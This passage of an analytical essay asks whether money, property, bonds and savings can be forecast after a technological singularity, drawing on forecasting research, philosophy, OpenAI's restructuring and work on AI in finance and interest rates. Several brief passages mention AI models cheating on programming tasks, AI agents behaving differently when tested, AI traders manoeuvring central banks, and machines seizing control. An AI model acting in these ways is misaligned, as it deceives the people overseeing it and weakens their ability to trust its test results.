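| 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear experts forecast well even 25 years ahead. They gave an average probability of 72% to cases where a country did become a nuclear power and 9% to the rest. Expertise didn't help with forecasts about borders, and after 25 years both groups did only slightly better than the base rate.

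So people have some foresight at 25 years, at least on some subjects. The numbers don't support much more than that, because the samples were small, the forecasters worked in a hurry, and Tetlock and colleagues deliberately picked things that change slowly. They describe their own work as posing easy questions in a placid period. They also fitted a curve to the scores and extended it. On that curve, the border forecasters fall to the level of a coin toss just after 50 years, while the nuclear experts still beat it after 100. But a coin toss is a very weak benchmark on nuclear questions, where someone who answered "no change" every time would have scored 0.12 at 25 years.

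In the same study, forecasters in 1997 estimated the probability that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat. The experts put it at 5% within ten years and the non-experts at 13%. No such weapon was used, so the experts scored better. Had one been used before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 over the 10- and 25-year questions against the non-experts' 0.73 (lower is better). Forecasters with the better record in ordinary times can therefore do worse when a rare and important event occurs. This makes a good record over the past 25 years weaker evidence that someone can forecast a singularity than that they can forecast the next 25 ordinary years.

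### Popper and the wheel

The philosopher Karl Popper, better known for the view that a scientific theory must risk refutation, thought he could show by logic that nobody can predict the course of history. His target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was thinkers such as Marx, who claimed to have found the laws by which one age must give way to the next. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument from Popper's preface. Its core is short:

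1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper thought the second premise was convincing in itself, because "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated it in *After Virtue* with a Stone Age man who predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When a friend asks what a wheel is, the man describes the rim, the hub and the spokes. In describing the wheel he has invented it, so nobody can invent it later as he predicted.

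The first premise is true, as the history of antibiotics shows. But "strongly influences" still allows for many things that new knowledge barely affects. Almost everyone who will be 30 in 2050 is already alive, so a forecaster can estimate their number quite well without knowing what anyone will discover by then.

The second premise is true of a discovery's content but much less true of everything else about it. The man in the story could have predicted, without inventing anything, that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy stones. The wheel is also an unusually convenient example, because describing a wheel is most of the work of inventing one. But people described flying machines for centuries before anyone could build one that worked. When the hard part of an invention is making it, a forecaster can name it in advance, guess roughly when it will come and work out some of its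 effects.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "predict" means. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who used the best knowledge of his day to predict mass starvation and could not have known what people would learn about growing food. The example shows that a discovery can overturn a forecast, but not that one probably will, and a forecaster who expects some surprises can lower her probabilities to allow for them. Popper himself exempted conditional predictions, such as those economists make. His argument works well against Marx's claim that capitalism must collapse, which McDonough says Marx himself undermined by publishing it, because capitalists could read his books and change their ways. The argument has very little force against a forecast that a country has a 70% chance of keeping its borders.

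MacIntyre's conclusion was milder than Popper's. According to *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, Dallas Baptist University's outline of the book for students, he found causes of unpredictability besides new ideas, including pure accident and people's ignorance of their own future decisions. But he also thought that much of social life is predictable, since people keep to timetables and statistical regularities persist.

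Popper's argument also makes no reference to superhuman minds. If it is sound, the future has been unknowable for as long as people have been learning things. A singularity would bring more discoveries per year, but that would not make the argument stronger. A singularity might eventually weaken the argument, which requires knowledge to keep growing. If superintelligences quickly learned most of what there is to learn, discoveries would then no longer upset forecasts.

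The essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb reaches a similar conclusion from rare events, again without assuming a singularity. In *Few and Far Between*, he defines a "Black Swan" as an event that nothing in the past pointed to, that has an extreme effect, and that people explain afterwards as if they could have seen it coming. His examples include the rise of Hitler, the collapse of the Soviet bloc and the spread of the internet. He argues that because such events drive history, people who cannot predict them cannot predict history either.

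Taleb goes too far when he infers that nobody can predict the course of events at all. The nuclear experts predicted rather well over a period that included several of the shocks he calls Black Swans. His practical advice is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the unpredictability claim. He tells people to adjust to the existence of Black Swans and to put themselves where they would gain from good ones. Following that advice requires some idea of where good surprises are more likely than bad ones.

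### Wall, fog and horizon

The future is always partly unpredictable, so the claim about the singularity has to mean something more than that. People who debated Vinge's idea in 1998 disagreed about what the difference was. Vinge himself, at least in 1993, pictured a wall at a single date, beyond which the future could not be forecast. Hanson saw no sharp boundary. He thought our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", and accepted only that new kinds of minds might thicken the fog somewhat. Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon", because a horizon depends on who is looking and moves as the observer does.

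Vinge, Hanson and Chislenko differ on how well a forecaster could predict the week after the singularity from the day before it. On Vinge's view, she could only guess, even though the week is so close. On Hanson's view, accuracy falls with distance in time and the date of the singularity has no special importance, so she could say a good deal about the week, less about the year and very little about the century. On Chislenko's view, how far ahead she could see depends on her own abilities. A person with no enhancements might see a few days ahead, while one whose abilities had grown along with the machines might see years.

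Chislenko thought that most people had already reached this point, since they had no working model of the civilisation they lived in. He granted that forecasts of population or oil prices may be fairly accurate, but doubted that such figures still reflected what was important. The same doubt can fairly be raised about Tetlock's results, because a list of questions from 1988 covers what seemed important then, and hardly anyone at the time would have thought to ask about the web.

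In *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*, an email of September 1998, den Otter objected to Lorrey's version of the horizon, which nobody ever reaches. He wrote that if the singularity begins when superintelligence emerges, it will happen at a fixed time, perhaps 30 years away, wherever the observer stands. But den Otter was talking about the arrival of superintelligence, while Lorrey was talking about the limit of what people can foresee, which can move even if the date of that arrival is fixed.

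Vinge argued for "singularity" over "horizon", partly by comparison with an embryo that becomes a child, in a message that Hanson posted on 19 September 1998. Vinge conceded that "horizon" had the advantage of implying that change would continue. But the word also suggested a traveller who is still the same person on arrival, and he doubted that identity would last through so large a change.

The reasons for expecting an enormous change leave open whether anyone can forecast it. A doctor looking at a four-cell embryo can predict that, if all goes well, the child will probably walk at about the age of one, even though the embryo will have changed enormously by then. She can predict this because billions of embryos have developed before, whereas no one has observed a singularity. The difficulty in forecasting a singularity then comes from the lack of earlier cases and has little to do with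 the size of the change.

### When everything runs ten times faster

A faster pace of change would shorten foresight even if nothing else about the future became stranger. Suppose a forecaster is useful across ten years of change at today's pace. If change runs ten times as fast, ten years' worth of it fits into one calendar year, and she is useful for one year. At a hundred times today's pace she is useful for about five weeks. In general, if S is the amount of change she can see across, in years at today's pace, and v is the speed-up, her prediction horizon is

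$$T = \frac{S}{v}$$

which shrinks as v grows but never reaches zero.

This assumes her errors depend on how much has changed, not on how long the change took. That seems roughly right for technology but wrong for many other things. Children would still take years to grow up, and astronomers could still predict eclipses as accurately as before.

From a distance, a sudden speed-up looks much like a point beyond which nothing can be forecast. Suppose a forecaster can see ten years ahead at the current pace of change, and the pace will jump tenfold on a known date five years from now. Half of her range covers the five years before the jump, and the other half covers only the first six months after it.

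| Years until the speed-up | How far past it she can see |
|---|---|
| 10 | not at all |
| 9 | about 5 weeks |
| 5 | 6 months |
| 1 | 11 months |
| 0 | 1 year |

Over a decade, the furthest date the forecaster can foresee moves forward by only one year, so when she reaches the original limit, she can still plan a year ahead. Because the limit moves so little, someone could easily mistake it for a fixed barrier, which may be part of what the science-fiction writers felt in the 1980s. A year of foresight is enough for someone who can change plans every month, but it doesn't help someone choosing a four-year degree.

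The speed of change alone puts an absolute limit on forecasting only if an infinite amount of change happens before some date. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If a forecaster can foresee ten years' worth of change, and each doubling counts as that much, she can always see across half of the time that remains. With sixteen years to go she can see eight years ahead, and with one year to go she can see six months ahead, but she can never see as far as the date itself. However, real growth has to depart from the formula before that date, so the absolute limit disappears.

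Without infinite growth, the claim that the future after the singularity cannot be forecast needs another basis. The obvious candidate is Vinge's premise that people cannot model superhuman minds even crudely. That premise supports the claim only if the minds would also control nearly everything, and if nothing people knew about the minds' goals, their origins or the limits of physics could make one outcome more likely than another.

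A forecaster should give up only if she is certain that a singularity will make forecasting impossible. Tetlock and colleagues describe a similar reply to sceptics, that giving the best forecasters no weight at all requires absolute certainty that some abrupt break has made the past useless as a guide. Suppose a forecaster would put the chance of some event in 2040 at 90% in an ordinary world. She thinks there is a 30% chance that a singularity will come first, in which case she could only guess and would say 50%. Her forecast should then be 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50%, or 78%.

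## Why money, property and contracts are said to be unpredictable

The unpredictability claim also has a version about institutions. An institution is a lasting set of rules together with those who enforce them, and money, property and contracts are all institutions in this sense. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Money, property and contracts work because certain facts hold today.
2. Superintelligence may remove any of those facts.
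3. So nobody can know what a share, a pension or a bank deposit held today will be worth afterwards, or whether it will mean anything.

The argument applies even if people fully understand superhuman minds, because they might still not know whose orders those minds will follow.

Most of the facts are so familiar that people leave them out of contracts. Human labour is scarce, for example, and most people get their money by selling it. If AI could do every job more cheaply, wages might fall below the cost of food and shelter, but money could still reach ordinary people in other ways. Pensioners already live on money they get without working. Companies could pay dividends, or governments could pay everyone a basic income, and the money would return to the companies when people spent it. Money needs something to be scarce, but that could be land or electricity instead of labour.

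Humans also enforce the rules. A landlord can evict a tenant because a judge will order the eviction and police will carry it out. If machines did all this work, the landlord's rights would depend on whom the machines obeyed.

States also need taxpayers, which may be partly why they treat their citizens well. Scott Alexander sets out this argument in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. A rich country needs educated workers who are free to move around, and once these workers have enough power, they demand a vote and a share of the wealth. A government with cheap AI labour would have less reason to give them either.

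Finally, property and contracts rely on the fact that owners die. An insurer who sells a 65-year-old an income of $10,000 a year for life may expect to pay it for 20 years, or $200,000 before interest. If medicine kept the customer alive for 200 years after the sale, the total would be $2 million, and an insurer with many such customers would go bankrupt long before then.

So superintelligence could plausibly remove some of these facts. But the conclusion also requires the premise that nobody can tell how likely this is.

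The economist John Maynard Keynes defended a premise of this kind in 1937 without appealing to superintelligence. He distinguished real uncertainty from roulette, where a player can calculate the odds. His examples of real uncertainty included the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the position of private wealth-owners in the social system in 1970. He thought there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of such things.

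By 1970, private owners had lost nearly everything in China and much of eastern Europe. In Britain and the United States they still had their houses and shares, though the richest paid very high taxes. Keynes was right that nobody could have calculated this in 1937, but anyone who read the newspapers that year had good reason to think a private fortune was safer in Switzerland than in Poland. That rough comparison passes Nielsen's test of predictability, which requires only grounds for thinking some possibilities more likely than others.

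### A bond that matures in 2076

Suppose an investor buys a 50-year government bond for $1,000 in October 2026. The government promises to pay her $40 a year and return her $1,000 in October 2076. Many things have to last until then for her to get what she hopes for.

| What has to last | How superintelligence might end it |
|---|---|
| The government, or a successor that accepts its debts | A small group or a machine takes power and cancels them |
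| The government's income | Wages disappear, and the taxes on them disappear too |
| A reliable record of who owns the bond | Forgery becomes so easy that nobody trusts records |
| The currency | People abandon it for another kind of money |
| The investor or her heirs as legal owners | The law stops recognising human owners |
| Courts that can make the government pay | No court can compel machines that are far more capable than it is |
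| Something to spend the money on | Everything she wants is free, or nobody will sell it to her |

The length of this list does not show that the chance of payment is unknowable. If each of the seven conditions has a 90% chance of lasting, and they are independent, the chance that all of them last is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. But they probably aren't independent. A coup by machines might end all seven at once, and if that were the only danger and had a 10% chance of happening, the bond would have a 90% chance of paying. The investor therefore needs to know how the conditions depend on each other, and she can't learn that by adding more conditions to the list.

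Governments have also broken and kept such promises when machines played no part. The Bolsheviks repudiated the tsars' bonds in 1918, while the successor of a Dutch water board still pays interest on a bond from 1648.

A forecaster might be fairly sure that the government will pay the bond in full but have very little idea how rich the investor will feel. If prices double every ten years, her $1,000 will buy only what about $31 buys now. If prices stay the same but the economy becomes a thousand times larger, she can buy the same groceries as before, but her share of the world's wealth will have fallen to a thousandth of what it was.

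### The warning to OpenAI's investors

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, once advised investors in its for-profit arm to treat their money more like a gift, because it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (Crouse, 2025) quotes this advice from the for-profit arm's operating agreement.

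OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a highly autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than humans, so it need not be a superintelligence. The warning fits the mild form of the unpredictability claim better than the strong form, because "may be difficult to know" does not mean "unknowable". Companies also have a legal reason to write such warnings, since disappointed investors sometimes sue.

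The rest of the arrangement assumed that money would still matter. OpenAI (2019) announced that its first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI expected to create far more value than it owed its investors and employees if it succeeded. If money had no role after AGI, there would be little point in deciding who should get the excess.

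OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* added that the nonprofit could cancel the company's obligations to shareholders if safety required it. Investors therefore had reason to think of their money as a donation even if banks and courts survived AGI unchanged. OpenAI also loosened the cap on returns before giving it up. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* quotes a 2023 report in The Economist that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. After ten such rises, a cap of 100 times the investment would have become about 620 times.

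In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) proposed to replace this structure with a company that had ordinary shares, because it needed more capital than it had imagined and investors who put in that much wanted "conventional equity". Crouse quotes another reason that Altman gave in May 2025. Altman thought the cap had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many great AGI companies.

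OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now own the same kind of traditional stock. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held roughly 27%. OpenAI's description of these shares does not repeat the warning about money. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives".

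Some of the new terms extend into the period that the old warning was about. The Foundation will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of about 17% a year until 2040. Altman expects abundant machine intelligence before then, so the parties are counting on share prices to still mean something afterwards. Under the older terms, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology would have ended once OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's access now lasts through 2032 and includes AGI models that an independent panel has verified.

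This is only weak evidence that OpenAI's leaders became more confident about the future of money. Someone completely unsure what would happen to money after AGI would have had good reason to sign the same contracts, because OpenAI's leaders needed capital and investors wanted ordinary shares. Crouse thinks Altman still believes that AGI might make the financial world unrecognisable, and that he needs conventional money until then.

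### Who would own what

Other people have made definite but conflicting forecasts about property after superintelligence. The most conservative is Max More's 1998 argument that if even a superintelligence needs money and the cooperation of people and companies, it has a reason to keep existing institutions going. For example, a machine that needs a factory next month will be able to buy one more easily than it can invent a replacement for property law. Institutions would then change more slowly than technology. But this reason lasts only while the machine depends on others, which it would no longer do for factories once it could build and defend its own.

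The blogger L Rudolf L expects capital to matter more than it does now. As Alexander summarises the argument, AI will do all the work, including the work of starting companies, so nobody will be able to get rich by working. Everyone will also have an equally good AI adviser, so all will earn the same return on investments. If one person starts with $1 million and another with $1,000, and both fortunes grow a thousandfold, the first is still a thousand times richer. The distribution of wealth would freeze at about the time superintelligence arrived, perhaps forever if people stopped dying. Even the poor might still live very well, as in a richer and more unequal Norway.

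The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have also forecast great inequality in a world where AI replaces human labour.

Even if everyone earns equal returns, taxes, spending and inheritance can still change the distribution of wealth. If a fortune grows by 5% a year after tax while the economy grows by 10%, its share of total wealth halves about every 15 years. Alexander considers heavy wealth taxes fairly likely if democracy survives. Voters tolerate rich people partly because the economy needs investors and entrepreneurs, and they may be less generous towards "immortal unemployed plutocrats".

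He also points out that saving could create new inequality. Suppose everyone receives a basic income of $50,000 and capital grows a thousandfold in a year. Someone who invests half has $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spent it all has only the next payment. People born before the singularity would have centuries longer to save than people born after it, so the largest gap might be between generations. Large families would split fortunes up. If a tycoon and each of his heirs have four children, every grandchild gets a sixteenth of the fortune. He thinks this will matter less, because some rich people will have few children or none.

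Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, has criticised economists who assume in such forecasts that property will persist. The criticism is fair if they leave the assumption unstated. If they state it, their forecast is conditional, and a reader can multiply it by a separate estimate of the chance that property persists. For example, if property has a 60% chance of persisting, and extreme inequality has an 80% chance if property persists, the chance of both is 48%.

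Many owners in history have lost their property. French nobles in 1788 held their estates under very old laws, but within a few years the revolution had abolished their privileges and seized the land of those who fled. Their old claims still kept some force, and in 1825 the restored monarchy compensated families for the seized land with government bonds.

Owners could also lose their property without a revolution. Shareholders might approve a complicated merger that strips them of most of their wealth because they cannot follow the documents and the other side's AI can. Or malicious software might show an investor a share price of zero and convincing fake news of the company's collapse, then offer to buy her shares for almost nothing. Shares are only useful to people who can find out whether they still own them. Markets could keep working for people with trustworthy information while everyone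 else gradually loses their savings.

Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, argues that owners of capital may lose power even if they keep their capital. Something like this happened to Europe's landed aristocrats, many of whom kept their estates during industrialisation while factory owners and bankers became more important. A person whose AI manager makes every investment decision might similarly stay rich for a long time while gradually losing influence.

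People disagree about whether today's shareholders might one day own galaxies. A superintelligence that could keep a galaxy for itself has no obvious reason to give it to someone who bought shares in 2026. Those who take the possibility seriously reply that AI companies already train their models to follow written specifications, which include obeying the law. If this training keeps working as the models improve, they argue, the later legal order may develop from the present one, because nobody will have both the power and the time to abolish property during the transition. Sceptics answer that companies wrote these specifications for chatbots, and that current models still cheat on some programming tasks.

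Distance also makes such claims much harder to enforce. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so a court on Earth that sent an order there would wait about five million years for a reply. A forecaster can therefore think it likely that someone will still own a particular flat in Paris and very unlikely that a human shareholder will own Andromeda.

### Finance when nobody can read the traders

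Financial markets could become much harder to understand even if ownership survives. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's meeting at Jackson Hole, examines this possibility and describes finance as "a web of credible promises". A saver can rely on auditors, supervisors and courts instead of checking her bank's accounts herself, because someone among them understands each part and can punish a bank that cheats.

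Brunnermeier's central concept is asymmetric understanding, in which AI agents understand how people will respond but people systematically misread the agents. This differs from the ordinary case where one side simply has more information. A car dealer may know that a gearbox is failing when the buyer does not, but the buyer knows what a gearbox is and can ask for an inspection or a guarantee. A person dealing with an AI agent may lack the concepts she needs to ask the right question.

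Brunnermeier's main example is the 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Commentators at first thought the program's 37th move in the second game was a mistake, and only later saw how strong it was. Once they understood the move, the asymmetry was gone. Brunnermeier worries about cases where people keep falling behind because the agents improve or change their behaviour faster than anyone can explain it.

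People can often predict what something will do without understanding it. Doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works, and the discovery did not change how they prescribed it. Trials were enough because aspirin's effects are stable and do not depend on whether anyone is testing it. An AI agent might behave differently when tested, and its past behaviour is a poor guide if it has a reason to act differently once people rely on it. This is a better argument than Vinge's comparison with goldfish because it identifies when prediction without understanding is likely to fail.

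Brunnermeier still makes several forecasts about a world with such agents. He expects prices to become less informative. When a company's shares rise today, other traders can often infer that someone has good news about it, but they can't infer this if they don't know how AI traders turn news into orders. He also expects prices to swing more widely, because people who can't tell why a price has fallen are reluctant to buy, so it falls further. Central banks would be at a disadvantage too, because AI traders could learn a bank's habits from its speeches and past decisions, while the bank could not understand the traders. They might manoeuvre the bank into rescuing them, and it might realise this only afterwards.

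He therefore recommends separate, slower markets where humans can go on trading if the AI markets fail, and simple, strict rules that give clever traders less to exploit. He doubts that regulators could rely on switching the AI traders off, because automated traders supply most of the buying and selling that others depend on, so a working alternative has to exist beforehand. When a blackout cut off card payments in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, people could pay only in cash, which was available because the older system still existed.

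The paper is a working outline about an extreme scenario, and Brunnermeier thinks the benefits of AI in finance will probably outweigh the risks. The evidence on how AI traders behave is also mixed. In experiments he cites by Anand and colleagues, simple learning algorithms coordinated with one another more than language models did, so the danger may depend on the kind of AI that traders use. But his reasoning is a problem for the strong form of the unpredictability claim, because he assumes that people cannot understand the most important traders in the market and still gives reasons to expect thinner markets and less informative prices. These forecasts depend on central banks and courts surviving, so they cover only some of the ways the 2076 bond could fail.

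### Adding the forecasts together

An example with invented numbers can show whether all this disagreement means that nobody knows anything about property after superintelligence. In it, a forecaster divides the possible worlds of 2076 into four groups and estimates the bond's chance of paying in each.

| World in 2076 | Chance of this world | Chance that the bond pays |
|---|---|---|
| Present property law largely survives | 50% | 85% |
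| States survive but cancel many old claims | 20% | 40% |
| Machines or a small group take control | 20% | 5% |
| Something nobody has thought of | 10% | no idea |

The first three worlds contribute 42.5%, 8% and 1%, or 51.5% in total. The fourth adds between 0% and 10%. The forecaster's overall chance of payment is therefore between 51.5% and 61.5%, even though she knows nothing about what happens in the fourth world.

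A more pessimistic forecaster might give the first world a 20% chance and the third a 50% chance. His total would be between 27.5% and 37.5%. The two forecasters disagree by enough to matter to a lender, but both can give an estimate, and they agree on how likely the bond is to pay in each world they can describe.

Most of the actual disagreement seems to be of this kind. L Rudolf L and the people who doubt that shareholders will own galaxies might well agree that property would survive if AI systems reliably obeyed national laws. They disagree about whether AI systems will obey those laws and who will write them. The strong form would have much better support if forecasters agreed that machines would obey the law, that democracies would survive and that voters would leave old fortunes alone, but still had no idea whether a bond would pay.

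The chances assigned to the four worlds are the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody can check them against earlier singularities. Tetlock's results suggest that forecasts about borders 50 years ahead are unreliable even without a singularity. The chances of payment within each world are better supported, since governments have honoured and repudiated debts under many kinds of regime. A careful forecaster would probably put the chance that a deed to Andromeda is honoured close to zero, and give a wide range for a bond that matures in 2076 and a higher, narrower one for a bank deposit that matures next spring.

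## How savers, investors and markets treat the claim

In January 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told a podcast audience not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years", because "it won't matter". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, reports his reasons. Musk expected AI to surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, and he thought everyone would eventually be able to have whatever they wanted. In June SpaceX's shares began trading and made him the world's first trillionaire, as Rogelberg (2026) reported. In October he called saving for the distant future "pointless", according to Money Talks News' *Elon Musk Says Saving for the Distant Future Is ‘Pointless.’*

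Musk's advice relies on a confident forecast that machines will produce plenty of everything and that ordinary people will get a share. Someone who thought the world after the singularity was unknowable could not give the same advice, because savings might be all that kept a person out of poverty.

### Saving when money may lose its value

Suppose a saver thinks there is a 40% chance that her savings will be worthless in 20 years. If she is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about the average outcome, she needs the other 60% of cases to pay 1/0.6 times as much, or about 1.67 times. Spread over 20 years, that is

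$$\left(\frac{1}{0.6}\right)^{1/20} \approx 1.026$$

so she needs about 2.6% a year more to break even. If she would otherwise have been content with 4% a year, she now needs about 6.7%. The extra return rises slowly at first and then steeply:

| Chance that savings are worthless in 20 years | Extra return needed each year |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 40% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 12.2% |
| 99% | 25.9% |

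Few people are risk-neutral about retirement, though. An extra $10,000 a year matters far more to a pensioner who has nothing else than to one who already has $100,000. Suppose a worker with no other pension has $100,000 to divide between spending now and spending in retirement, her savings earn no interest, and an extra dollar does her half as much good whenever her spending doubles. If she is sure she will need her savings, she should save $50,000. If there is a 40% chance that her savings will be useless to her, she should save $37,500. At the same 40% chance, a more cautious worker, for whom an extra dollar does only an eighth as much good when spending doubles, should still save about $45,800.

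The 40% has so little effect because, if savings turn out to be useless, the worker who saved less has gained only some extra spending at a time when she already had plenty. In the other futures, saving too little leaves her poor. Her decision is the same whether savings would become useless because a government cancelled them or because everything was free.

Even complete ignorance about the future would leave a reason to save. If the first worker has no idea whether money will keep its role and puts the chance at 50%, she should save about $33,300. The strong form of the unpredictability claim therefore supports, at most, saving somewhat less.

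The example assumes that savings, if they still work, will be as useful as they are now. AI could make them less important by making goods cheap, or more important by taking away wages. Timing also favours saving. Gulf News' *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?* points out that people have to decide while they are still earning, and by the time they know what rent and care will cost them in retirement, they may have few working years left. They can spend any surplus later, but they may have no wages to make up a shortfall.

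The economist Allison Schrager replied to Musk in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (Schrager, 2026), a column reprinted in The Straits Times. She argued that if AI resembles railways or electricity, shares will rise, but not by enough to make up for how little Americans save. If AI disappoints, shares will fall and people will clearly need savings. If it cures cancer, people will live longer and need money for more years. This last point does not quite answer Musk, who expects the extra years to cost nothing. Schrager replies that old people will still want human company and care, which machines cannot make abundant. She agreed that nobody needs a pension if AI kills everyone, but thought people should not base their retirement plans on that possibility.

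Olivia Mitchell, who studies pensions at the Wharton business school, objected that even if AI makes the world much richer, there is no guarantee that the wealth will reach everyone, according to Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*.

### Savers who expect a catastrophe

Some people who work on AI safety have stopped saving for retirement, but others who are just as worried have not. Business Insider asked six of them about their finances, and Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* summarises the answers. Their estimates of the risk from AI do not all refer to the same event, since some include catastrophes short of extinction.

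| Researcher | Estimated chance of AI catastrophe or extinction | Saving for retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% within a century, unless humanity changes course | Saves as much as he can |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% in his lifetime | Still plans for retirement |
| Nate Soares | Over 50% within ten years | Has paid nothing in for a decade |
| David Krueger | Over 50%, possibly within five years | Spends no time planning for it |
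| Adam Gleave | 15% over several decades | Saves more than before |
| Andreas Kirsch | Thinks extinction possible | Has not changed his plans |

The six people show that the size of the risk someone fears doesn't determine what to do about it. Journalists chose them, so they are not evidence of how researchers in general behave. Yampolskiy told Business Insider that a 99.9% chance of extinction leaves a 0.1% chance of survival, and that he would prefer not to be poor if he survives. Taken literally, this makes sense only if he fears poverty a great deal. With a 0.1% chance of needing her savings, the first worker in the example above should put away only about $100 of her $100,000, and the more cautious one about $9,100. But his estimate covers a whole century, so he may think his chance of reaching retirement is much better than 0.1%.

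People can also stop paying into a pension but keep saving. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, was putting nothing into his 401(k), the standard American retirement account. He wanted money he could get at in a catastrophe, according to Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023). The economist Anton Korinek and his wife Sharon had gone further by not saving for their children's college education and deciding to take an extra, very expensive holiday.

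Gleave expects AI to make it harder to earn a living, so he is saving more. He has put some of his money into chipmakers and other companies that would profit from AI. He told Business Insider that if AI turns out not to matter much, he will lose money on those shares but will have many years of wages to earn it back. This is a sensible hedge, although it works only if shareholders keep their legal rights.

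### Interest rates as a forecast

The Korineks reacted as traditional economic theory predicts. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, used that theory to argue that investors' beliefs about AI should affect long-term real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. They considered one outcome in which AI makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year and another in which it causes human extinction. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be either much richer or dead in 20 years. In both cases fewer people lend and more people borrow, so interest rates have to rise.

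The simplest version of the theory is the Ramsey rule. With a term for the risk of extinction, it is

$$r = \rho + m + \gamma g$$

In this equation, r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, m is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. If growth were 30% instead, the rate would be 31%. With growth of 2% and a 2.5% yearly chance of extinction, it would be 5.5%. A 2.5% yearly risk adds up to about 40% over 20 years, so lenders in this case want almost the same extra return as the risk-neutral saver.

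Share prices would be a worse guide. Fast growth raises companies' future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and extinction would wipe them out.

The argument depends on real interest rates following expected growth, which some earlier researchers had doubted. Chow and colleagues found that when yields on inflation-linked government bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada were higher, the economy tended to grow faster over the next 10, 15 or 20 years. The evidence is weaker than the number of points on their graphs suggests, because the periods overlap. The 20 years after 2000 and the 20 years after 2001, for example, have 19 years in common. They found similar results with surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. But all of this evidence comes from ordinary rates of growth, and nobody has observed what interest rates do when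 investors expect 30% growth.

Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument in a January 2023 blog post. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or the markets were badly wrong. In August 2026, rates still looked low to the economics writer Matthew Klein (2026). In *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, he compared them with rates during the productivity boom that began in the mid-1990s, and thought they should be higher if another lasting boom was coming.

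Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that "economic growth" can mean different things. If growth mostly brings cheaper versions of what people already own, an extra dollar in 2046 will do them little good. But if it brings a treatment that adds twenty healthy years of life, people might save hard to afford it, and interest rates could fall.

### Bond yields around AI releases

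Low interest rates have many possible causes, so the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at how rates changed when investors received news about AI. Their paper, *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (2025), reported that yields on long-term American government bonds typically fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price, so the yield falls when the price rises. A fall of a tenth of a percentage point raises the price of a bond with a single payment in 20 years by about 2%.

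The July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) extends the study to 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, and yields still fall. To check whether this might be luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of each release, and after adjusting for the number of different bonds tested, a result this extreme would occur by chance about 4% of the time. With 30 days on either side, it would occur about 13% of the time, so the evidence that the fall lasts is weaker.

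They then divided the releases by how forecasts of general AI's arrival changed on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The typical forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases that seemed to bring general AI closer, which is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' theory predicts.

If the simple theory is right, investors must have responded to each release by expecting less growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the 30 releases together would have lowered expected annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 2.9 points. Better chatbots seem unlikely to have persuaded investors to expect so much less growth, and Andrews and Farboodi look for other explanations.

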